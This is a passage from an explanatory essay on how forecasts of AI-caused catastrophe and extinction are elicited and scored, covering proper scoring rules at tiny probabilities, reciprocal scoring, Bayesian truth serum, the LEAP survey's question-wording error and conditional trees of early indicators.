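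Nardo also thinks the forecasts are becoming vaguer. *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future five years ahead, and Kokotajlo wrote it alone over a weekend. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked only two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges for its dates. Nardo reads this as a sign that politics now matters more and that nobody can predict it. The wide ranges could equally be an improvement, since a range that reflects the forecasters' uncertainty is better than a precise story that comes true by luck.

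Forecasting a catastrophe from AI requires knowledge of both AI and politics. In the XPT, people who thought the risk was low often argued that regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use, which is a prediction about politics. Superforecasters have a strong record on elections and diplomacy a few months ahead, but they underestimated AI. Kokotajlo has a good record on AI but was wrong about much of the politics. A team with both kinds of forecaster would know more about the two subjects together, but the XPT put superforecasters and specialists on the same teams, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of eight.

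## Measuring skill at very small probabilities

The XPT's two estimates of extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both much smaller than the probabilities on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the question writers for IARPA's competition chose events they judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. The writers avoided questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, because nearly everyone would get them right.

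A forecaster can get a good overall score despite large errors on rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a one-in-a-million event, the forecast is ten thousand times too high, but it will almost certainly add only 0.0001 to the squared error, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The same problem affects forecasts of quantities, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples in which forecasts are well calibrated in general but not for extreme values.

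### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard such errors are to detect. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

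To check this, let *q* be G's floor of 0.01 and *p* the true probability of an event. The forecasts differ only when *p* is below *q*, and F's expected lead in log score on such a question is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The first term is negative because G scores better when the event happens, and the second is positive because F scores better when it doesn't. Integrating from 0 to *q* gives F's average lead over all questions. The first term contributes −*q*²/4 and the second about *q*²/2, for a total of about *q*²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Under the Brier score, F's expected lead is (*q* − *p*)² on each rare question, and its average over all questions is *q*³/3, or 0.00000033.

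Chance can easily outweigh a lead this small. The log score of even a forecaster who reports true probabilities varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 times F's lead. If F and G each answer *N* different questions, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(0.5/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the lead is 1.645 times that standard deviation, which takes about two billion questions each. The essay's figure is lower because its footnote uses only 1/*q*⁴, without the constants.

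The number falls a lot if F and G answer the same questions. Their scores are then identical on the 99% of questions where they agree, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed if each answers different ones | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
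| Questions needed if both answer the same ones | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| Number of those with a true probability below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

An organiser who asked only about rare events would therefore need roughly a thousand questions. G's forecasts would imply about ten events, but about five would happen.

G also exaggerates only mildly, because half of the events below the floor have true probabilities above 0.5%. Gross overestimation is easier to detect, provided that there are enough independent rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers, a rival gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none occurs. If the first forecaster was calibrated, the chance of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Under the rival's forecasts it was almost certain, so the record favours the rival by about twenty to one.

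### Whether global catastrophes supply enough cases

By the same calculation, 99 independent dangers would all have to fail to occur before the XPT's estimate of a 3% risk looked as doubtful as this, and 787 before its estimate of 0.38% did. But both estimates are for human extinction by 2100, which gives only one case to observe. Dividing the period into years doesn't help, because each year's risk is correspondingly smaller and the chance of reaching 2100 without extinction stays the same.

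Dividing the risk by cause gives a few more cases, but they are not independent. In the podcast interview discussed earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger points out that advances in AI could raise the risks from both biology and nuclear weapons. Such dependence can make even a large number of cases nearly worthless. If a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring would set off all 300 dangers at once, the chance of seeing none of them is 99%.

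The XPT's questions for 2030 won't supply many cases either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths and the use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties among the outcomes the organisers will follow. Both groups expected about two such health emergencies by 2030, so these are not rare events.

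Smaller disasters are much more common. Dam failures, factory explosions and coups in particular countries could supply thousands of questions with low probabilities, and a contest on them would show who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, though not who understands AI. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledged in 2022 that no one had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters produce teams that can handle low-probability risks.

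### Whether the scores reward exaggeration

The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives a score of negative infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone unsure about a small risk should therefore report the higher end of their range, and that this may inflate estimates of the danger from AI.

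Forecasters get the best expected log score by reporting their average probability, not the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is about 0.1%. Reporting 1% instead would lower the expected score by 0.0067, slightly more than the 0.0059 lost by reporting one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, but suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what people call a "true belief". The mean is still the better guide to how often things happen. If the forecaster's uncertainty is well founded, about one in a thousand such dangers will occur. But the mean doesn't show that most of the risk comes from a 10% chance that the danger is serious.

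Real forecasters may care about more than their expected score. Someone who fears public embarrassment might raise a low estimate in case the event happens. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) studies how payments based on proper scoring rules can bias reports when the payments are large or the forecaster has a financial stake in the event. But this bias can't explain the XPT's main estimates of extinction, because Karger says the organisers relied mostly on forecasts for which they had offered no reward for accuracy. Scoring those forecasts against the outcome would have rewarded the lowest estimates.

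*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) makes the opposite complaint, that current scores do too little to penalise people who ignore rare disasters or to reward those who foresee them. This is certainly true until a disaster happens. Suppose each of many independent dangers has a 1% chance of occurring. Until the first one occurs, a forecaster who gives each a one-in-a-million chance will outscore one who correctly gives each 1%. There is a better than even chance that none of the first 68 will occur. When the first disaster does happen, the complacent forecaster loses 13.8 points of log score and the accurate one loses 4.6.

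### Taleb, Tetlock and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection to scoring yes-or-no forecasts, which is that decisions depend on how much harm an event does as well as on how likely it is. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The trader is being consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the expected change is then a loss of 2.3%.

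The same applies to disasters. Let *K* be some threshold, such as a million deaths, and *P*ₓ the probability that the death toll exceeds *x*. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected harm from events above the threshold as

*K* × *P*ₖ + ∫ *P*ₓ d*x*,

where the integral runs from *K* upwards. The first term is what the harm would be if every such event stopped exactly at the threshold, and the integral adds the harm beyond it. For a bell curve with a high threshold, the integral is relatively small. Under a power law, where *P*ₓ falls in proportion to *x* to the power −α, the average event above the threshold is α/(α − 1) times as large as the threshold. That is 1.5 times for an α of 3 and 7.7 times for an α of 1.15. Two dangers can therefore have the same 1% chance of killing more than a million people even though one has an expected toll from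 such events five times as high as the other's.

If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and past averages don't predict future ones. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put pandemic deaths in this category. They call assessing such risks through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" and recommend extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes. For dangers that multiply, as infections do, Taleb et al. want evidence of safety before people go ahead, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

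Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never designed their tournaments to measure such risks. They see the two programmes as complementary, because better forecasters make any warning system more accurate, while the level of caution determines how many false alarms are acceptable. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament results, a system that catches half of all real events raises a false alarm in 16% of cases where no event occurs if it relies on superforecasters, and in 31% if it relies on ordinary forecasters.

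Their best argument is that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but separating these from serious ones requires some judgment of how likely each one is. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that they have good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. Taleb and colleagues want proof that the benefit is useful even for ordinary events. They ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. Tetlock's side responds with a larger change, asking what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had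 risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). Tetlock reads it as an argument that the two approaches complement each other, and Taleb as an argument that they don't.

Taleb's point about the size of the loss matters less for extinction, because the death toll has a ceiling. It matters more for what the XPT called a catastrophe, which could kill anywhere from about 800 million people to nearly everyone. Asking about several death tolls would help, since the answers would trace the curve Taleb wants. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of deaths in a great war should cover the whole range of outcomes. Extreme value theory, however, needs a record of large events, which exists for pandemics and floods but not for AI.

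### Better ways to ask

People may also have little feel for small probabilities. 80,000 Hours cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction but put the chance at about 15%.

The XPT's organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The organisers then showed the same people a list of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for new estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although respondents had received no new information about AI.

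The second set of answers is not obviously better. The superforecasters and specialists in the XPT put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's new figure for all causes combined. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number.

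The survey changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suspects the format, because people usually meet "1 in X" in connection with very unlikely events such as lottery wins. Pighin et al. (2023) cite an experiment that gives this some support. People were keener to buy a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a 3.7% chance. If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, people may choose a smaller probability to express the same concern. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more. An Institute employee thought that how the question was asked had probably affected superforecasters and specialists less than the public, but by 2024 the organisers had not tested this on either group.

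Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, but researchers can repeat the test with many causes of death and check the answers against official statistics. Karger said in 2024 that early results from such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part.

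*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes further tests the Institute was planning. One would check whether forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities. Another would use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities. A commenter on the post suggests first asking people for the order of magnitude, for example whether a risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower estimate.

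All of these tests use events whose probabilities someone can work out, and a person who is good at judging deaths from lightning may still know nothing about AI. Karger proposes intermediate questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now. Technology could change the answer, so today's rate is only a partial guide. A series of such questions could show how quickly accuracy declines as past frequencies become less relevant, although forecasters would have some past frequency to start from on even the hardest questions.

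## Scoring forecasters against one another

Scoring forecasts of human extinction against the outcome would favour whoever reported zero. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts instead. This can produce a score within days for a question about the next century. But the score measures agreement with other forecasters, which is useful only if trying to agree brings people closer to the truth.

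### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them at random into two teams that have no contact with each other. Both teams receive the same questions. Members share research and arguments within their team, and then each submits a forecast. The organiser pays each member a prize that shrinks with the square of the distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

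Scoring forecasters against another team's median removes the reward for reporting zero. If that median is 3% for extinction, a forecaster who reports 0% has a squared error of 0.0009, whether or not humanity later goes extinct. This penalty is small compared with the 0.01 for missing by ten percentage points on another question. But because the target is a probability rather than 0 or 1, the organiser could compare logarithms instead, which would make 0.3% as far from 3% as 3% is from 30%.

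The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. A reader can win without any view about beauty, and forecasters might likewise agree on a number without studying the question.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. If Anna and Bob answer 0, Charlie can win only by answering 0, even if he has done the modelling and believes the answer is 500 million. The same reasoning applies to the other two answers. The game therefore has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in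 which nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, and only one of them involves serious modelling.

To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the modelling and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the game does. They also assume that anyone who does the modelling expects the others to do it too and reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then know that answers of 0 and 100 million cannot win, so they also do the modelling.

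This argument is weaker for the version with two teams and a median. One hard-working forecaster can spoil every lazy agreement when all the answers must match, but can't move a median. If eleven members of a team answer 0 and Anna answers 500 million, the median is still 0, and anyone on the other team who expects this should answer 0 too. The two-team version therefore needs about half of each team to be like Anna, and the other team to know it. This is one reason the method relies on people with a reputation to protect.

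### What the model assumes

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Let θ be the true answer, *f* a forecaster's report, *f̄* the average report of the other forecasters, and *e* the forecaster's effort. The forecaster's satisfaction is

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

The first term is the forecaster's own desire to be right, with strength α. The second is the prize for agreeing with the others, with strength π, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The best report is a weighted average, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give as

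*f* = [α × (best guess of θ) + π × (best guess of *f̄*)] / (α + π).

In the model, research gives each forecaster a signal, which is the true answer plus a random error with variance 1/*e*. The errors are independent and average zero, and nobody has any other information. A forecaster's signal is therefore their best guess of both the truth and the others' average. Both parts of the formula give the same number, so the forecaster reports the signal honestly. A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile, which makes the signals more precise.

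Even a weak desire to be right matters. Suppose everyone adds 10 to their signal. The average will be 10 too high, and a forecaster who cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth will do best by adding 9. If everyone adds 9, the best response is to add 8.1, and so on down to zero. If forecasters care only about the prize, any shared exaggeration is stable.

Even forecasters who care about the truth can correct only the exaggerations they know about. The model assumes that their research contains no shared error, which is a much safer assumption for forecasts of next month's weather than for forecasts of the distant future.

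### The test on month-ahead questions

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether forecasters lose accuracy when they try to predict other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or given impossible answers. Participants answered ten questions about outcomes on 30 June, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

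Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each. In the second, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. The main measure was each person's squared error, standardised so that one unit equals one standard deviation in the control group. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The second measure used five percentiles of each person's range of possible outcomes, from the 5th to the 95th.

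| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. On full ranges, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring. The experiment could not show that the two methods are equally good, even for best guesses. The group averages (not medians) were −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and −0.18 for Brier scoring, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on the difference. Reciprocal scoring could therefore lose most of the benefit of Brier scoring or none of it.

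The results suggest that people responded to the incentive as intended. On seven of the ten questions, the group paid to match the superforecasters had a median forecast further from the superforecasters' median than the group paid to match reality did. The participants apparently had no special insight into how superforecasters think, so they tried to predict the superforecasters' answers by predicting the events.

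However, the participants in this test were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were competing for a prize that depended on the outcomes and so had a reason to predict those outcomes accurately. When two panels predict each other's forecasts about the year 2100, neither panel has this incentive.

### The COVID-19 policy tournament

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the two-panel version on questions nobody could ever settle. They recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters each, with 22 forecasters in the final sample, and asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19. The forecasters then estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. The difference between the two estimates is the policy's expected effect. Nobody can check this effect directly, because nobody can observe deaths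 both with and without the policy.

The tournament lasted two weeks. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates for 2020. Karger and colleagues then compared the combined ranking with later research.

| Policy | Median forecast of lives saved in 2020 | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak evidence of an effect in several studies |
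| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | Stricter mask rules probably more effective than closing schools and universities |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | See above |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the weakest evidence of lower mortality |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | Limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures |

The forecasters' ranking agrees with most of this research, except on stay-at-home orders, which they considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they described was stricter than most American ones. That may be true, but the comparison is loose, because the later studies covered different versions of the policies and often measured infections instead of deaths. They can support the ranking but not the number of lives saved.

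The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams can therefore agree closely about which policies are better while the forecasters as a whole badly misjudge how serious the problem is.

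### From next month to next century

The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes mostly from questions like the temperature in Sydney, where forecasters can look up past temperatures and those who study them carefully will probably reach similar and fairly accurate answers. On extinction by 2100, more effort does not reliably lead forecasters to the same answer or to the right one. In the XPT, where reciprocal scoring was one of the incentives, superforecasters and specialists did a lot of research and still disagreed by a factor of eight about the risk of extinction from AI.

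In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues predict that accuracy will fall as forecasts extend further into the future, but more slowly under reciprocal scoring than under ordinary scoring. They reason that people make bolder, more theory-based forecasts when they won't learn the result for decades, and that a score within days should make them more careful. But the report's curves are projections, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how quickly accuracy will fall.

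Shadowing is a proposed way to test whether people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well, and at how many years ahead that connection disappears. Whenever an organiser asks a question that will take years to resolve, two teams each forecast the answer and predict the other team's forecast. The organiser scores the predictions about the other team immediately and the forecasts of the event once the question resolves. This could produce useful results for forecasts five or ten years ahead long before anyone could test the method on forecasts a century ahead.

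Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and recommend trusting it only where it demonstrably reduces random variation or bias, or helps predict something that people can check.

### If every forecaster holds the same false belief

Suppose the true chance of a danger is 0.1%, but every member of both teams believes it is 3%. Both medians will be 3%, and everyone who reports 3% will receive a perfect score. A forecaster who discovers the true chance and reports it will be the only one to lose money.

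The model gives the same result. If every signal contains a shared error *b*, the average forecast is θ + *b*. A forecaster who doesn't know about the error still reports their signal. That signal's expected squared distance from the average is 1/*e*, however large *b* is, but from the truth it is *b*² + 1/*e*. A bigger prize makes people work harder, which reduces 1/*e* but not *b*, so the forecasts cluster more tightly around the wrong answer and look more convincing. Adding forecasters doesn't reduce *b* either.

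A forecaster who knows about the error has a reason to hide it. Their best report is θ + *b*π/(α + π). If they care nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, they will report a number nine tenths of the way from the true value to the false one.

Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should choose people who have been accurate and well calibrated on many subjects, because forecasters who expect the other team to be unbiased have no reason to imitate a bias. Choosing forecasters this way addresses the problem of people distorting their reports because they think others are wrong, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares without noticing. The 2022 report accepts that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

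*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median specialist on the panel (LEAP) expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, and that superforecasters generally expected slightly less progress than specialists. Nearly a quarter of the specialists expected at least 90% by 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. If LEAP had scored its members against the panel's median in 2025, the specialists who expected at least 90% would have done worse than colleagues who said 75%.

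### Private information and published medians

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore anything the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues give the example of an important article in a language that few people read. A forecaster who uses it may become more accurate but will move away from the other team's median.

Their solution is to use large teams that share information freely. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should then assume that the other team has found it too. But for a team of twelve, the size they recruited in 2020, the chance of missing it is 28%. The calculation also assumes that whoever finds the article can persuade the others. In the XPT, months of discussion persuaded few people. And if the private information is an AI company's unpublished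 results, the other team may have no chance of finding it.

Cheating and laziness are easier to deal with. Two friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret and using more than two teams. To discourage lazy guesses, they suggest having judges reward good written explanations.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method depends on two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another than by seeking the truth. They doubt the first for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second became doubtful when the XPT's organisers published the medians of 0.38% and 3%. Forecasters paid for accurately predicting a new panel's estimates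 can now use one of these figures as a focal point and adjust slightly. Later estimates may therefore converge even if forecasters have learned nothing new about the risk.

The COVID-19 tournament suggests that this is a real temptation even without published results. Of the nineteen forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. Their most common reason, which all seven gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median even if it was wrong. They could see their own team's median on the tournament's website after the first four days.

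A difference of 15% is small compared with the disagreements about AI. But the forecasters in that tournament had plenty of evidence to study, and an existing median would probably have influenced them more without it. Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 report that the logic fails if the teams can guess each other's starting views. Organisers can hide a current team's forecasts, but they can't make people forget a well-known earlier result. They can ask each person separately for their own belief and for a prediction of the others' answers. If the predictions cluster around a published number and the beliefs don't, the incentive is probably producing the agreement.

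### Bayesian truth serum and other ways to score peers

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people by comparing their answers with other people's. In the best-known alternative, Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest is the logarithm of

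(share of people who gave your answer) ÷ (average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. Honest answers should do best on average, because people who hold an opinion tend to take this as a sign that others hold it too. They therefore expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

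This method can reward an informed minority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong, so their predictions lower the average predicted share of correct answers. Suppose 30% answer no and the average prediction was 20%. Everyone who answered no receives ln(30/20), or 0.41, and everyone who answered yes receives ln(70/80), or −0.13. Reciprocal scoring would have favored the majority's answer.

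But Bayesian truth serum can't detect a false belief that everyone holds. If all the participants give the same wrong answer and expect everyone else to do so, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone scores the logarithm of 1, or zero. The method also works only if the informed minority knows it is a minority. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Their view would probably have been less common than the group predicted, which would have lowered its score whether or not it was correct.

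Karger and colleagues review an experiment in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys, but an honest forecast of extinction can still be wrong. They also cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that applies more directly to their own method, reciprocal scoring. When two people earn more the closer their answers are, their answers reveal what is common knowledge between them. Reciprocal scoring should therefore be good at collecting what informed people know that they all know, but bad at collecting what only one of them has worked out.

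### When the answer is a panel's future opinion

LEAP has used a related method to ask about the overall speed of AI progress. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, of which the rapid one was closest to some AI company leaders' predictions. They asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

Unlike in reciprocal scoring, the people whose opinions settle the question will have seen AI's progress up to 2030, so a false belief that everyone shared in 2025 may no longer be common. But forecasters are still predicting how many people will choose a scenario, not how likely it is to happen.

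In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Murphy and colleagues treated the two as the same, writing that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem that month, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out three questions that Murphy and colleagues had confused.

| Question | What the answer is |
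|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by 2030? | A probability about AI |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A probability about the panel |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | A number of people |

The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first. In an example close to titotal's, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share they should expect on average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is 35%, even though they think rapid progress has only a 23% chance. If LEAP had scored it by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, because that is the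 more likely result.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The published 23% may therefore combine answers to different questions. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it remains unclear which question panellists thought they were answering.

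Ezra Karger defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a panel's verdict at least gives the organisers something to score. The design can also separate someone's own view from their forecast of the group's. In his example, a stubborn panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. Karger also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions.

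titotal accepts that some questions should be scorable, but replies that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. One panellist might answer 50% because they think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that everyone will recognise it. Another might answer 50% because they think that the panel will choose at random. titotal recommends asking first for a plain probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and then for forecasts of the panel's verdict, which the organisers can score in 2030.

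## Turning a distant claim into questions that resolve sooner

Peer scores arrive quickly, but they only measure agreement. Another approach is to test forecasts against early indicators, which are events that resolve soon and whose outcomes should change the probability of a later event. For example, someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 may have to raise or lower that figure because of something that happens by 2030.

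### How much an indicator can tell

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and gives some indicator a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will raise the risk to 30%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the present one:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Anyone who expects to be more worried on average after seeing the answer should be more worried already. The equation also limits how strong an indicator can be. Observing an event that had a 20% chance can't raise a 10% risk estimate above 50%, because the event and the catastrophe together would then be more likely than the catastrophe alone.

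A question can be easy to resolve and still be worthless. Anyone will be able to check whether a particular AI company moved its headquarters before 2030, but if the forecaster would put the risk of the catastrophe at 10% either way, they learn nothing about that risk from the answer.

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measure how informative a question is by how much a forecaster expects its answer to improve their log score on the distant question. The forecaster above, who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, expects a log score of −0.325. Learning whether the indicator happened would raise that to −0.281 on average, a gain of 0.044. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would raise it to zero, a gain of 0.325. The indicator therefore provides 0.044/0.325, or about 14%, of the largest possible gain.

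In general, let *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is the expected log score with its sign flipped. If the risk is now *p*, the indicator has probability *c*, and the risk will become *p*₁ if the indicator happens and *p*₀ if it doesn't, the share is

1 − [*c* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*).

Shocking events that will probably never happen score low on this measure. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening supplies about 0.5% of what there is to learn, even if it would raise the risk from 10% to 90%.

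### Asking specialists for indicators

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each to find out whether specialists could suggest better indicators than the questions already on forecasting sites. Twenty-one were specialists in AI or related risks, and three were superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise this estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and said how much it would change their estimate. Next, the interviewee assumed that this event had happened and looked for a further sign by a later date, such as 2050. This chain of events and probabilities is called a conditional tree. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

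Most of the suggestions were too vague to resolve, so the researchers rewrote them as 75 precise questions. One is whether AI systems will have shut many people in some country out of ordinary life by 2030. It lists several ways this could happen, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year.

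Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each one that passed this first screening. They also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. These are some of the average scores, as a share of everything there is to learn about extinction by AI.

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
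| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the main problems of keeping superintelligent AI to its intended goals, by mid-2027 | Sites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test, by 2030 | Sites | 0.27% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own, by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
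| A question about language models and chess | Sites | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. About 33% of the full interview set concerned harm done by AI, compared with 10% of the questions on the sites, which dealt more often with how fast AI is advancing.

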